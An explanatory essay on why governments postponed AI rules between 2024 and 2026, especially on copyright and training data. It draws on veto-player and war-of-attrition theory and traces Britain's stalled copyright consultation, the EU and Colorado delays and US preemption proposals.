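# Regulatory Deferral in AI: How Rules Stall Between Opposed Industries, What Fills the Gap and Who Gains

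## What it means to postpone a rule

Regulatory deferral is a government's decision to delay making a contested rule, or bringing it into force, while treating the question as still open. The decision may be public, as when a legislature moves a law's start date back by a year, or tacit, as when a promised bill never appears. The practice is older than AI. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of “Not Now”*, observed that American agencies often answer demands for rules with "not now", and Jacobs (2014) compared agencies that choose not to decide with courts that avoid hard cases.

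Between 2024 and 2026, the British government, the European Union, California and Colorado each put off AI rules that they had promised, drafted or passed. The rules mainly concerned whether developers may train AI systems on copyright works without permission, who pays when an AI system does harm, and what precautions the makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) must take.

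### Deadlock, deferral and default

In a deadlock, each organised group can block the rules the others prefer, but none can pass its own. For example, publishers and record labels may be able to block a law that lets AI developers copy freely, while the developers are able to block one that makes them pay for every work.

Deadlock is a balance of power, while deferral is a government action, and either can occur without the other. Governments can defer rules for reasons unrelated to rival lobbies. Sunstein and Vermeule note that agencies have limited resources and must set priorities. When the EU delayed part of its AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, legislators wanted companies to have the relevant technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A postponed rule is therefore weak evidence of deadlock unless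 one can also identify the groups blocking it.

The default is the set of rules and practices that apply while no new rule exists. What the law requires can differ a good deal from what happens in practice. In Britain, a developer who copies protected works to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, explains that rights holders usually enforce this through private lawsuits, so an unlicensed developer risks a claim for damages but probably not prosecution. But developers can train elsewhere, and ministers acknowledged in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they often choose countries with more flexible copyright law. A British novelist's legal right may therefore do little to stop a company from training on the novel abroad.

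The effects of defaults also change while nobody amends them. Galvin and Hacker (2019), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "policy drift" for the change in a policy's results when lawmakers fail to update it for new social and economic conditions. They add that polarisation and gridlock have made drift more common. An unamended copyright statute from the 1980s has different effects once companies copy works by the billion, and lawmakers who leave the text alone accept those effects.

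### Deferral and the decision not to regulate

Some governments decline to write AI rules because they think existing law is better, which is different from postponing them. Dickinson (2026) defends that choice in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that legislators cannot gather enough information about a fast-changing technology and so write rules before the issues have settled. In this account, large technology companies, as the best-organised interests, then shape the details, and heavy procedure makes the rules hard to revise, so they become outdated. Dickinson argues that general law on fraud, contract and injury already covers new tools without naming them, and that judges can adapt it case by case, so the absence of an AI statute usually leaves no gap to fill.

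A government defers a rule when it states or implies that the question is open, gives no final answer, and leaves the default in force. A decision not to regulate also leaves existing law in force, but it is a final answer. Australia gave one in October 2025. Some technology firms wanted a copyright exception that would let developers train on Australian works without permission or payment. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, and in an interview published by the Attorney-General's Department, Rowland presented the refusal as a source of certainty for creators. The British government, reporting on the same issue in March 2026, dropped its preferred option, chose no other and promised to collect more evidence. British publishers therefore had to guess what the law would be in two years, without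 the kind of answer that Australian publishers could rely on when negotiating licences.

A government can reopen a decision it has presented as final. In December 2025 Australia also announced that it would rely on existing laws to manage AI risks, retreating from earlier plans for tougher rules, according to Reuters's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). By July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising mandatory national standards and an Office of AI, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. In September Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported a leak showing that the government was considering ways to allow training on local content. Rights holders' groups objected in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), criticizing a reported plan to shelter developers from copyright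 claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The groups have an interest in the outcome, and their letter relies on press reports. Still, the position that had seemed certain in October 2025 was in doubt within a year. The distinction between deferral and refusal therefore describes a government's position at a given time, and firms act on that position even though it may change.

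The British government has argued both against legislating on AI and for waiting, which blurs the line between rejecting a rule and postponing it. At the governing Labour Party's 2026 conference, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told an interviewer that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". That is an argument against legislating, though Buyers thought it overstated the law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before national legislation. His position is deferral, because it leaves the question of domestic legislation open. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) found that the government still had no timetable for a bill.

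### The forms deferral takes

Postponement rarely carries that name. In AI policy it has taken at least six forms:

- Another consultation or a mandated study: the UK Parliament ordered the copyright report in a 2025 data law after the training question had dominated debate on that law.
- A veto: Governor Gavin Newsom of California rejected SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill for frontier models, and promised further work on the subject.
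- Withdrawal of a proposal: the European Commission dropped its draft AI Liability Directive for want of foreseeable agreement, but would consider a new version, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* records.
- A later start date: the EU moved its main duties for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to December 2027.
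- A bar on lower governments acting: a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- A bill never introduced: Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models and had introduced no such bill by December 2026.

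A later start date looks like the mildest of these, since the rule survives with a known start date. The EU's delay fits that description, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading it as a broad pause. In Colorado, however, delay gave opponents time to get a different law. The state's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was due to start in February 2026, but legislators failed to agree on amendments in a special session and moved the date to 30 June 2026, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) recounts. A federal lawsuit followed, and the state's attorney general undertook not to enforce the original act that summer while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The replacement swapped the act's risk-based framework for disclosure requirements,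 as Duball reported in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

A bill that has not been introduced has no timetable. Ministers reportedly planned a narrow British AI bill, then delayed it by at least a year in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 included no AI legislation. Parliament never voted the idea down, and the government continued to act on AI. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it powers to inspect AI companies and test their products, as Smith (2026) described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

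### Legal ideas behind the disputes

A government can control a risky activity before harm occurs or impose liability afterwards. Under the first approach, a developer might have to test a system, document it or obtain approval before selling it, and a regulator can penalise a breach even if nobody was hurt. Under the second, the developer may proceed but must compensate people it wrongfully injures. Liability appeals to Dickinson because it lets courts work from known facts. But it depends on the victim being able to identify the cause, afford a lawsuit and find a defendant able to pay. When a government defers rules that would apply before harm occurs, liability under general law usually remains, so the practical question is how often victims can meet those conditions.

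A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Courts commonly enforce it through liability, by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Legislators can also write the duty into a statute. Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025) explains that Colorado's original act required developers and users of certain AI systems to exercise "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. Such open wording can outlast a particular technology, but a company may not learn exactly what it required until a regulator or court applies it.

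Copyright gives authors control over copying of their work, with exceptions. Training an AI model raises copyright questions because developers normally copy texts, images or recordings before the model can learn from them. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts, so copyright holders and developers can disagree about whether training takes expression or only extracts information.

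In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Courts can apply these factors to AI even if Congress has never mentioned it. Britain and Australia have lists of specific permitted uses, and a court cannot simply add one. While legislators delay, American judges can therefore settle much of the question of whether AI training is allowed, whereas a new permitted use in Britain needs Parliament.

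The permission most often proposed is a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence. Britain has had one since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. The EU's 2019 copyright directive also allows commercial mining, unless the rights holder has opted out by reserving the work. Under an opt-out, the developer no longer has to find the owner and get a licence, and the owner must instead find an effective way to refuse. The News/Media Alliance letter calls the usual tools for refusing (registries and instructions to web crawlers) burdensome or unworkable.

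In the United States, federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can forbid them to legislate on a subject at all. Whether preemption defers regulation depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes. The House draft would pair its three-year bar on state laws with duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would also override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Preemption without any federal substitute would extend the effects of Washington's deadlock to states that had managed to legislate.

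### How a bill dies

In the US Congress, both chambers must pass the same text within a two-year term, or the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again. Most bills never get out of committee. In the Senate, sixty of the hundred members must usually agree to end debate, and a president's veto stands unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Dickinson cites a tracker that lists more than 150 AI bills from the 2023–24 Congress. Bills can stall in state legislatures too. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, follows a House bill that two committees had cleared by early May 2025, but that then went to the election law committee and stayed there.

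The European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then agree on one text. The treaties set no deadline for their first round of negotiation, so a proposal can remain pending for years until the Commission withdraws it. Withdrawal at least leaves a record, as when the Commission listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme and published the formal notice that October.

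A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so its bills seldom lose a final vote. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and a bill that has not passed when the parliamentary session ends falls unless the house agrees to carry it over. The larger obstacle comes before a bill is introduced, because ministers decide which bills to put forward and can drop a proposal that divides two important industries before anyone publishes a draft. A count of defeated bills would therefore miss much of the deferral in Britain.

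### What happens meanwhile, and who gains

While a rule is postponed, existing statutes and gap-fillers govern conduct. Gap-fillers are the arrangements that take the place of the missing rule: a court ruling, a developer's own safety policy, a licence between a publisher and an AI company, or an executive order. They differ in whom they bind, who can change them and whether outsiders can enforce them.

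Delay may favour established firms, meaning those already large in their market when the government postponed the rule, over entrants. An established AI developer may already hold the data and users that a later rule would make costly to acquire, and it can afford lawyers while the law is unclear. But the creative industries have established firms too, and a major publisher can negotiate licences that a small press cannot. On Dickinson's account, however, early, detailed rules entrench large companies, so holding back should help entrants. Evidence that big firms grew during a delay would not settle which view is right, since they might have grown as fast, or faster, under the postponed rule.

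## Why opposed industries produce delay

Publishers and AI developers don't vote on laws, so their dispute can stop one only by dividing legislators or giving them a reason to avoid the subject. Political scientists and economists worked out how this happens well before AI, mostly by studying budgets, labour law and health insurance.

### Who can block a change

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) uses the idea to compare very different constitutions by their capacity to change policy. The United States has three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. A coalition government has one for each party, and a British government with its own majority counts as a single veto player.

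Veto players can block change even when they all dislike the present law. Suppose the possible copyright rules lie on a line from 0, where developers must license every work they train on, to 10, where they may copy freely. A country has two veto players, and each votes for any rule nearer its ideal than the present one. One sympathises with publishers and wants 2, and the other sympathises with developers and wants 8. If the present law is at 5, the first accepts only rules below 5 and the second only rules above 5, so nothing can pass. If the present law were at 9, both would accept any rule between 7 and 9.

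Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses "winset" for the set of rules that could replace the current one. With the law at 9, a third veto player whose ideal is 8.5 would shrink the winset to the rules between 8 and 9. A third player whose ideal is 6 would leave it unchanged, because that player accepts every move the other two accept. An extra veto player can therefore narrow the possible changes or leave them unchanged, but never widen them, and the effect depends on the distance between the players as well as their number.

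Tsebelis reports that in sixteen European countries, governments passed fewer significant labour laws the further apart their veto players stood, even after accounting for how long each government lasted. In the EU, any member state could block legislation until the mid-1980s. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in voting by qualified majority, and the member states completed the single market within five years.

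Tsebelis counts institutions and parties as veto players, but not lobbies. An industry gains a veto by winning over one of these players, so in Washington two opposed industries need only one ally each to stop each other. The theory fits Britain less well, because it predicts little delay where there is a single veto player, yet British ministers have held back on AI. Explaining why requires asking what they gain by waiting.

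### Waiting for the other side to give in

Veto players determine whether a law can change at a given moment, but not how long a stalemate lasts. Economists studied how long stalemates last because governments often let debt grow or inflation continue for years after everyone agreed it had to stop. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, argued that each group held out, hoping another would bear the cost.

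One of their cases is France after the First World War. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister, a centrist, proposed raising income tax by a fifth across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes and the Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both opposed it. For the next eighteen months nothing was done, while inflation rose sharply and capital left the country. The programme that finally worked, under Raymond Poincaré in 1926, closely resembled one he had tried in 1924.

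Alesina and Drazen treat such episodes as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give in loses. Biologists had used the model for two animals fighting over a prize. In a simple version for AI copyright, publishers and developers each lose c a month to legal fees, lobbying and postponed business while the question stays open. The side that outlasts the other gets a rule worth G more to it than the rule it would get by giving in.

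Neither side can plan to quit on a known date, because the other would then wait one day longer, so in the model each side's quitting date must be unpredictable. Waiting another month costs a side c and brings some chance that its rival gives in, which would be worth G. If that chance times G were more than c, neither side would quit, and if it were less, both would quit at once, so the monthly chance must equal c/G. Since either side may yield, the chance that the dispute ends in a given month is about 2c/G, and the expected delay is G/(2c) months.

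With G = 120 and c = 2, each side gives in at a rate of one in sixty a month, and the expected delay is 30 months. With c = 4, it is 15 months. Either way, waiting costs each side 60 on average, so together they spend 120, as much as the winner gains. The monthly chance of a side giving in never changes, so the age of a dispute doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. With c = 2, a stalemate that has already lasted three years still has 30 months to run on average, and about one stalemate in seven lasts more than five years.

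In Alesina and Drazen's full model, each side knows its own cost of waiting but can only guess the other's. Each holds out until the cost of waiting a moment longer equals the chance that the rival yields in that moment, multiplied by the gain if it does. As time passes, each learns that its rival's cost is not among the highest. Without this uncertainty the delay can vanish, because a side known to have the higher cost gives in at once. The simple version, with equal and known costs, also has solutions in which one side yields immediately. The model shows that a long delay can be rational for both sides, but not whether any particular delay arose this way.

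Two of their results carry over to AI rules. Groups hold out longer when the final settlement is more unequal, because there is more to win. Countries that soften the harm of inflation, for example by linking wages to prices, should also take longer to end it. Gap-fillers may delay laws in the same way. If a market in licences cuts each side's monthly cost from 4 to 2, the expected wait for a law doubles from 15 months to 30.

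### When one side prefers the default

The simple version assumes that waiting hurts both sides. In the full model, each group pays half the taxes and suffers some loss from inflation until there is a settlement, after which the loser pays a larger share of the taxes. If the loser's share is 70%, a group whose inflation loss is less than 20% of the tax bill is better off waiting forever than losing, so it never gives in.

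A developer can be in the same position. Suppose it spends 2 a month on lawsuits and lobbying while the law is unsettled, and would pay 5 a month for licences under the rule publishers want. It has no reason to concede, however long the dispute lasts, and even more reason to wait if it profits from the default. The delay then lasts until the publishers yield or something outside the contest changes.

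If the publishers know all this, the model predicts that they will settle early on the developer's terms. But they too may prefer the default to defeat. They might lose 3 a month to unlicensed copying now and expect to lose 4 under a law that permitted it, because they could no longer sue. Then neither side concedes, and the delay can last indefinitely. Something similar may have happened in France in the 1930s, when the government again ran large deficits, but without high inflation. Alesina and Drazen suggest that the costs never became painful enough to make any group concede before the Second World War.

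Outside events can break such a stalemate. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested the war-of-attrition model on a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilise in a crisis, when newly in office, when they held large majorities and when the executive faced fewer constraints. This is good evidence about budgets and inflation, but weaker support for that model in particular, since a strong new government with few veto players should find it easier to pass almost anything.

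One can test who benefits from the default by comparing each group's current situation, in practice as well as on paper, with its situation under the rule its rival wants. A group that does better now should favour further study, later start dates and leaving matters to existing law. The test is stronger when the default changes. If a court ruled that training on unlicensed books was unlawful, developers who had been content to wait should start asking for a statute, and publishers should lose interest in one. If both sides kept their positions, their stated reasons for wanting or opposing a law would look more sincere.

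Alesina and Drazen simplified their model in ways that matter for AI. It fixes the winner's and loser's shares in advance, so the groups cannot bargain over a compromise, but legislators can offer one, such as an opt-out or a levy that pays authors. It solves the contest for two groups and leaves open what happens when several groups remain and fight a second round. It also treats each group as a single actor, although a large publisher that sells licences during the delay suffers less than a small press that cannot. In a contest between two industries, harm to the public affects the contest only if one of them loses money or support because of it, so neither has to concede sooner just because the danger from an unsafe AI system is growing.

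### What politicians gain by leaving it

Politicians can benefit when an industry dispute never reaches a vote. In *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, Graber (1993) found that when an issue split a governing coalition and any decision would lose its leaders supporters, American leaders often steered the issue to the courts. Judges then take the blame, and campaigners on both sides put their energy into lawsuits instead of elections. Leaders who privately favour one outcome may get it without voting for it, and can still criticise the judges in public.

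His starkest case is slavery. Laws of 1850 and 1854 allowed appeals to the Supreme Court in disputes over ownership of slaves, whatever the sum at stake. One senator observed that Congress had "enacted not a law but a lawsuit". In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Court struck down the limits that Congress had once placed on slavery in the territories. Party leaders used the same tactic in commercial regulation. They could not agree how far the federal government should control monopolies, so they made the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 exceptionally vague and left the judges to decide.

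*Legislative Deferrals* (Lovell, 2003) traces this practice through American labour law. Unions celebrated the Clayton Act of 1914 as a historic victory, but the Supreme Court read its labour provisions so narrowly that they failed. Lovell argues that legislators had deliberately left the hard questions to the judges to escape responsibility for the answers, whereas the usual account blames judges for taking away what unions had won from elected politicians. Graber and Lovell both rely on a few detailed histories, which show that legislators do this but not how often.

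AI copyright meets Graber's condition wherever a governing party wants support from both the creative industries and technology investors. Members of Congress can avoid choosing between them by waiting for judges to rule on fair use. British ministers have no equally convenient way to avoid the choice, but a consultation can postpone it for a year or two. They may also want the information it gathers.

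Politicians can avoid even that much by keeping a subject off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz described this in 1962 as a second face of power, alongside winning open votes. Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) applied the idea to American social policy. Researchers who looked only for changes to the rules had concluded that the welfare state was stable. Under that approach, the failed health reform of the early 1990s did not count as a change, even though many people went without the insurance it would have given them.

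An opposition party may block a bill even when the bill would benefit it. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, model a government that offers to update an ageing law and an opposition that can refuse. Voters blame the government for the outdated law, so refusing improves the opposition's chance of taking power. The opposition usually uses the threat of refusal to win concessions, but it does refuse when the law is already close to what it wants and the damage is still small, even though the update would have left everyone better off. Their example of a law that has aged badly is twentieth-century copyright law, as applied to the training of language models. In their model a law can go without an update even if no industry opposes one, so a stalled AI bill does not by itself show that lobbying played a part.

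### Drift, and why legislators do not simply delegate

Policy drift can be deliberate, as Hacker showed. Those who gain as circumstances change only have to stop others from updating the old policy, rather than win a vote for a new one.

His example is a 1974 American law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which let them avoid state rules and stop sharing medical costs with other firms. After that, they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. Many of them began defending the exemption only after they had reorganised around it. A default can likewise gain supporters while legislators wait, and a company that at first disliked legal uncertainty may later fight to keep the freedom it brings.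 The case also bears on preemption, because the clause stopped states from regulating these plans and Congress failed to regulate them instead.

Hacker distinguishes drift from conversion, in which officials or judges adapt an existing rule to a new purpose without amending it. Conversion is easier when the rule leaves them discretion. American fair use gives judges that discretion, while Britain's list of copyright exceptions gives them little, so a failure to legislate should lead to more adaptation by judges in the United States and more drift in Britain.

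Legislators who cannot agree on a rule might still agree to let a regulator write one and keep it up to date. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain why with a model in which the effect of an unchanged law can move in either direction. Suppose two legislators must both consent to any change. One wants an outcome of −1, the other wants +1, and the law now produces 0. Next year, outside events will push the outcome to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and whichever legislator likes the result will block any correction.

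Suppose one legislator wants an outcome of +1 and the other wants −1, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. Without a regulator, the first has an even chance of losing 0 or 4, an average of 2. If both let an agency hold the outcome at 0, each loses 1 for certain. Both are better off delegating, although neither would accept the other's rule.

Callander and Krehbiel find that legislators still seldom remove drift completely, because the majority that controls the agenda can use the situation to extract gains from the rest. The bargain to delegate also depends on nobody knowing which way events will move the outcome. If both legislators expect it to move to +1, the one who wants +1 loses nothing by waiting and would lose 1 by delegating, and so refuses. AI training may be closer to this case. If developers expect unlicensed training to become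 harder to undo each year, their allies have little reason to hand the question to a neutral agency now.

### Or governments may not know what to do

A government may also postpone a rule because it does not know which rule would work. Waiting makes sense if useful evidence will arrive soon, a mistaken rule would be hard to reverse, and the risk is not growing too fast. Dickinson's argument that legislators cannot learn enough about a fast-changing technology supports this explanation, although he goes further and concludes that they should leave the matter to general law.

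Not knowing what a rule will do differs from the uncertainty in a war of attrition, where neither side knows how long the other can hold out. But the two can be hard to separate, because people may not know whether a reform would help them. Alesina and Drazen mention that Fernandez and Rodrik explain delays in trade reform this way. In an example with 100 voters, 40 are sure to gain from a reform. Of the other 60, 15 would gain 1 each and 45 would lose 1 each, but nobody knows which. The reform would benefit 55 people, but it fails by 60 votes to 40 because each of the 60 expects to lose 0.5 on average. Novelists who cannot tell whether licensing would bring them any income may hesitate for the same reason.

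The two explanations of delay lead one to expect different evidence:

| What to look at | If industries are waiting each other out | If the government lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute | The parties argue over who should pay | The parties argue over what a rule would do |
| Later proposals | Similar proposals return after earlier defeats | Proposals change as studies report |
| The end of the delay | It follows an election, a crisis or one side's exhaustion | It follows the arrival of the missing evidence |
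| Calls for more time | They come mainly from groups that do better under the default | They also come from experts with no stake |
| The government's conduct | It holds open-ended reviews | It names the questions, sets a date and tries rules it can reverse |

The first two rows and the mention of elections draw on patterns that Alesina and Drazen found in their historical cases. No single sign is decisive. An election can bring in ministers who read the evidence differently, and a government that truly lacks knowledge may be too disorganised to say what it needs to learn. Comparing different issues would give stronger evidence. If governments settle technically uncertain questions that no major industry contests, but stall on well-understood questions that two industries contest, conflict is the better explanation.

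Industries also influence how much governments know. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments from companies, universities, campaigners and others to American federal agencies in 40 AI proceedings. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than the other groups, and universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. Regulators who rely on consultations may learn less than they hope from the firms that know the technology best. But the study counted citations, so it would miss a company's account of its own experience, and it did not examine whether missing evidence slowed any rule.

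Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove that the group captured the regulator. The same caution applies to a missing rule. Developers who profit from a delay have a motive to cause it, but showing that they did also requires evidence of what they asked for, whom they persuaded and what that person then blocked.

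## The stalled rules on copyright and AI training

Britain's attempt to settle how copyright applies to AI training left an unusually full record of what each industry asked for. The government put forward a preferred option in December 2024 and had dropped it by March 2026 without choosing another. Australia, the European Union, the United States and California have also left parts of the question open, but their existing laws and what developers can do in the meantime differ.

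### Four options and a preference

The British consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad text and data mining exception, so that developers can copy works without permission.
- Option 3: create the same exception with an opt-out for rights holders, and require more transparency about training data.

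Ministers preferred option 3, an opt-out similar to the EU's rule. They wanted rights holders to control the use of their work and developers to have easy, lawful access to large amounts of material, and the opt-out seemed to offer something to both.

Suppose an illustrator posts drawings on a public website. Under option 3, a developer could copy them to train a commercial model unless the illustrator had reserved the rights in a form that software can read. If the drawings were behind a paywall, the developer would first have to pay for access. The exception covered only copying for analysis, so a developer whose model later reproduced a recognisable drawing could still infringe copyright.

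### The fight between Lords and Commons

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. It dealt mainly with data sharing and digital identity, but peers used it to press the copyright issue. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed making AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. Her proposal would have helped copyright owners enforce whatever rights they had, without choosing between the consultation's four options.

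The government used its majority in the Commons to remove the proposal, but peers kept sending back new versions. On 12 May 2025 they backed one by 272 votes to 125. MPs rejected it two days later, and ministers invoked the Commons' privilege over public spending because enforcing disclosure would cost money. The bill went back and forth until June, when peers gave way.

Peers had asked for a duty on developers to disclose their training data. The Act instead obliged ministers to assess the economic impact of all four options and to report on the use of copyright works in AI development. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister's written answer, gives deadlines of 18 December 2025 for a progress report and 18 March 2026 for the assessment and full report. The Act set no date for a decision.

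Britain had a single veto player, in Tsebelis's terms, because the government could win any vote in the Commons. It defeated disclosure in every Commons vote on it, but never put its own preferred exception to a vote. Ministers could therefore block a rule, but it is unclear whether they could have persuaded their own MPs to pass one.

### What the responses showed

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. The UK Government reports that 81% of respondents chose option 1 and 10% chose option 0. Only 3%, about 350, supported the option ministers preferred, and even fewer supported option 2.

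These figures show how many people the creative industries could mobilise, which matters to a minister deciding which side to disappoint. They do not measure public opinion, because respondents selected themselves, most came from the creative side, and many copied or adapted template answers from campaigning organisations.

Options 0 and 1 also had more in common than their labels suggest. Many supporters of option 1 thought the existing law on copying was strong enough and wanted help enforcing it, above all through disclosure of training data. So about nine respondents in ten wanted copyright to stay at least as strict as it was. Small rights holders had the most trouble using their rights. The Creators' Rights Alliance said individual creators, whom it represents, struggled to get large AI firms to engage with them at all. Some small publishers were doing better. The Independent Publishers'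 Guild said 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were negotiating to do so.

The technology sector was divided. Google supported a modified opt-out, and the trade body techUK said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition argued for a broad exception. The coalition, which represents young British technology companies, feared that the other options would widen the gap between startups and the largest firms.

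### Why AI developers disliked the opt-out

British law comes close to requiring a licence for every work used in commercial training. Several makers of foundation models (general-purpose models trained on very large datasets) opposed Option 3, even though it appears to move the law partway towards the free copying that a developer might want.

AI developers expected too many owners to opt out. Training a foundation model can take billions of items, and the owners of the most valuable works have the strongest reasons to reserve them. If opting out were easy, a developer in Britain would still need licences for much of what it wanted most, so the proposed copyright exception would have changed little.

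Compliance could also be expensive. OpenAI feared that every new training run would require a legal review to find newly reserved works, followed by removing those works and retraining the model. The cost depended on details that the two industries disputed. For example, a photo agency might reserve its rights in a picture on its own website, while the same picture also appears on the site of a newspaper that licensed it. Many rights holders wanted the reservation to cover the picture everywhere. Developers generally wanted to check for a reservation only at the web address where they collected a copy, and only at the time they collected it.

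The largest developers told the government that they trained their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States, where they rely on fair use. A British exception with conditions therefore offered them little that they didn't already believe they had. This is a limit of veto player models, in which each player compares a proposal with the present law. A firm that can move its training abroad compares the proposal with foreign law instead.

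Creators opposed the same option for the opposite reason, expecting too few owners to opt out. Many individuals used a template response to say that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights. Sony Music Entertainment argued that without a workable opt-out, option 3 would be the same as option 2.

Both fears could come true at once if large publishers reserved their catalogues and most illustrators did not. Developers would then lose the works they valued most, and individual artists would lose control of theirs. Officials described one scenario in which most works were reserved and another in which few were, and concluded that they could not forecast which was more likely. That uncertainty made the compromise unattractive to both sides, since each judged it by the outcome it feared.

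### What the impact assessment could and could not estimate

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that Parliament demanded, measures the size of the creative and AI industries but not how any copyright rule would affect them. The creative industries added £146 billion to the British economy in 2024, nearly 6% of the total, and the AI sector added about £12 billion. These figures overlap because about £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, which include AI firms. The remaining £84 billion comes from the other creative industries, such as advertising, film and music.

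Officials put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and named no preferred one. They did give the likely directions:

| Option | Likely gain | Main risk or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Licensing grows anyway | Britain stays unattractive for training general-purpose models |
| 1. Stronger copyright | More licensing income | Some foreign developers delay their models in Britain or leave the market |
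| 2. Broad exception | The most growth in the AI sector | Less investment in creative work |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Some growth in AI, perhaps more licensing | Everything depends on how many owners opt out, and whether it works |

The evidence that copyright was holding British AI back was weak. Officials knew of no frontier model training in British data centres. British companies' share of the world's "notable" AI models had fallen from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to none in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably a barrier, but expensive energy and scarce computing power could also explain the fall. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, only about 1% of businesses said copyright risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. That survey covers businesses in general, only about a quarter of which used AI, so it is a poor guide to the few that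 train models.

Officials also compared the world market in training datasets, about £2.2 billion, with total investment in AI in 2024, about £197 billion, and concluded that data was not among the largest costs. But developers have obtained much of their data without paying, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would owe if every owner could demand a licence.

The largest unknown was how American courts would rule on unlicensed training. If they allow it, developers can go on using British works in the United States, and the market for licensing freely available works in Britain may stay small. If they rule against the developers, licensing could spread worldwide without any British legislation. Ministers therefore had reason to expect to learn something by waiting, but they did not say which rulings would be enough for them to decide.

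### A report without a decision

On 18 March 2026 ministers announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer their preferred approach. They also declined to pursue a broad exception "at this time". On option 1, they proposed no change to the law on models trained abroad because they feared developers would withdraw their products from Britain. Ministers had set aside every proposed change, which left the existing law in place, but they did not adopt it as their answer.

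Ministers discussed two alternatives. One was a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research or online safety, which would not let developers train a model to generate competing music or pictures. Ministers said this option needed more evidence. The other, an idea that the Indian government was considering, would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed but require them to pay. Ministers thought it would be hard to find a rate that all sides considered fair.

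The government said it was waiting because there was "no consensus" and the evidence was limited and uncertain. The evidence had been no better in December 2024, when ministers were willing to state a preference. The main change was that they now knew how many people opposed it and that the developers it was meant to help were divided. Disagreement is therefore a better explanation than lack of evidence for why ministers dropped their preference. Lack of evidence is a more plausible reason for not naming a replacement, since ministers had commissioned research on licensing and on how copyright affects AI firms, and the American lawsuits were unresolved. But if the government had been waiting mainly for evidence, it could have set a date for a decision, and it did not.

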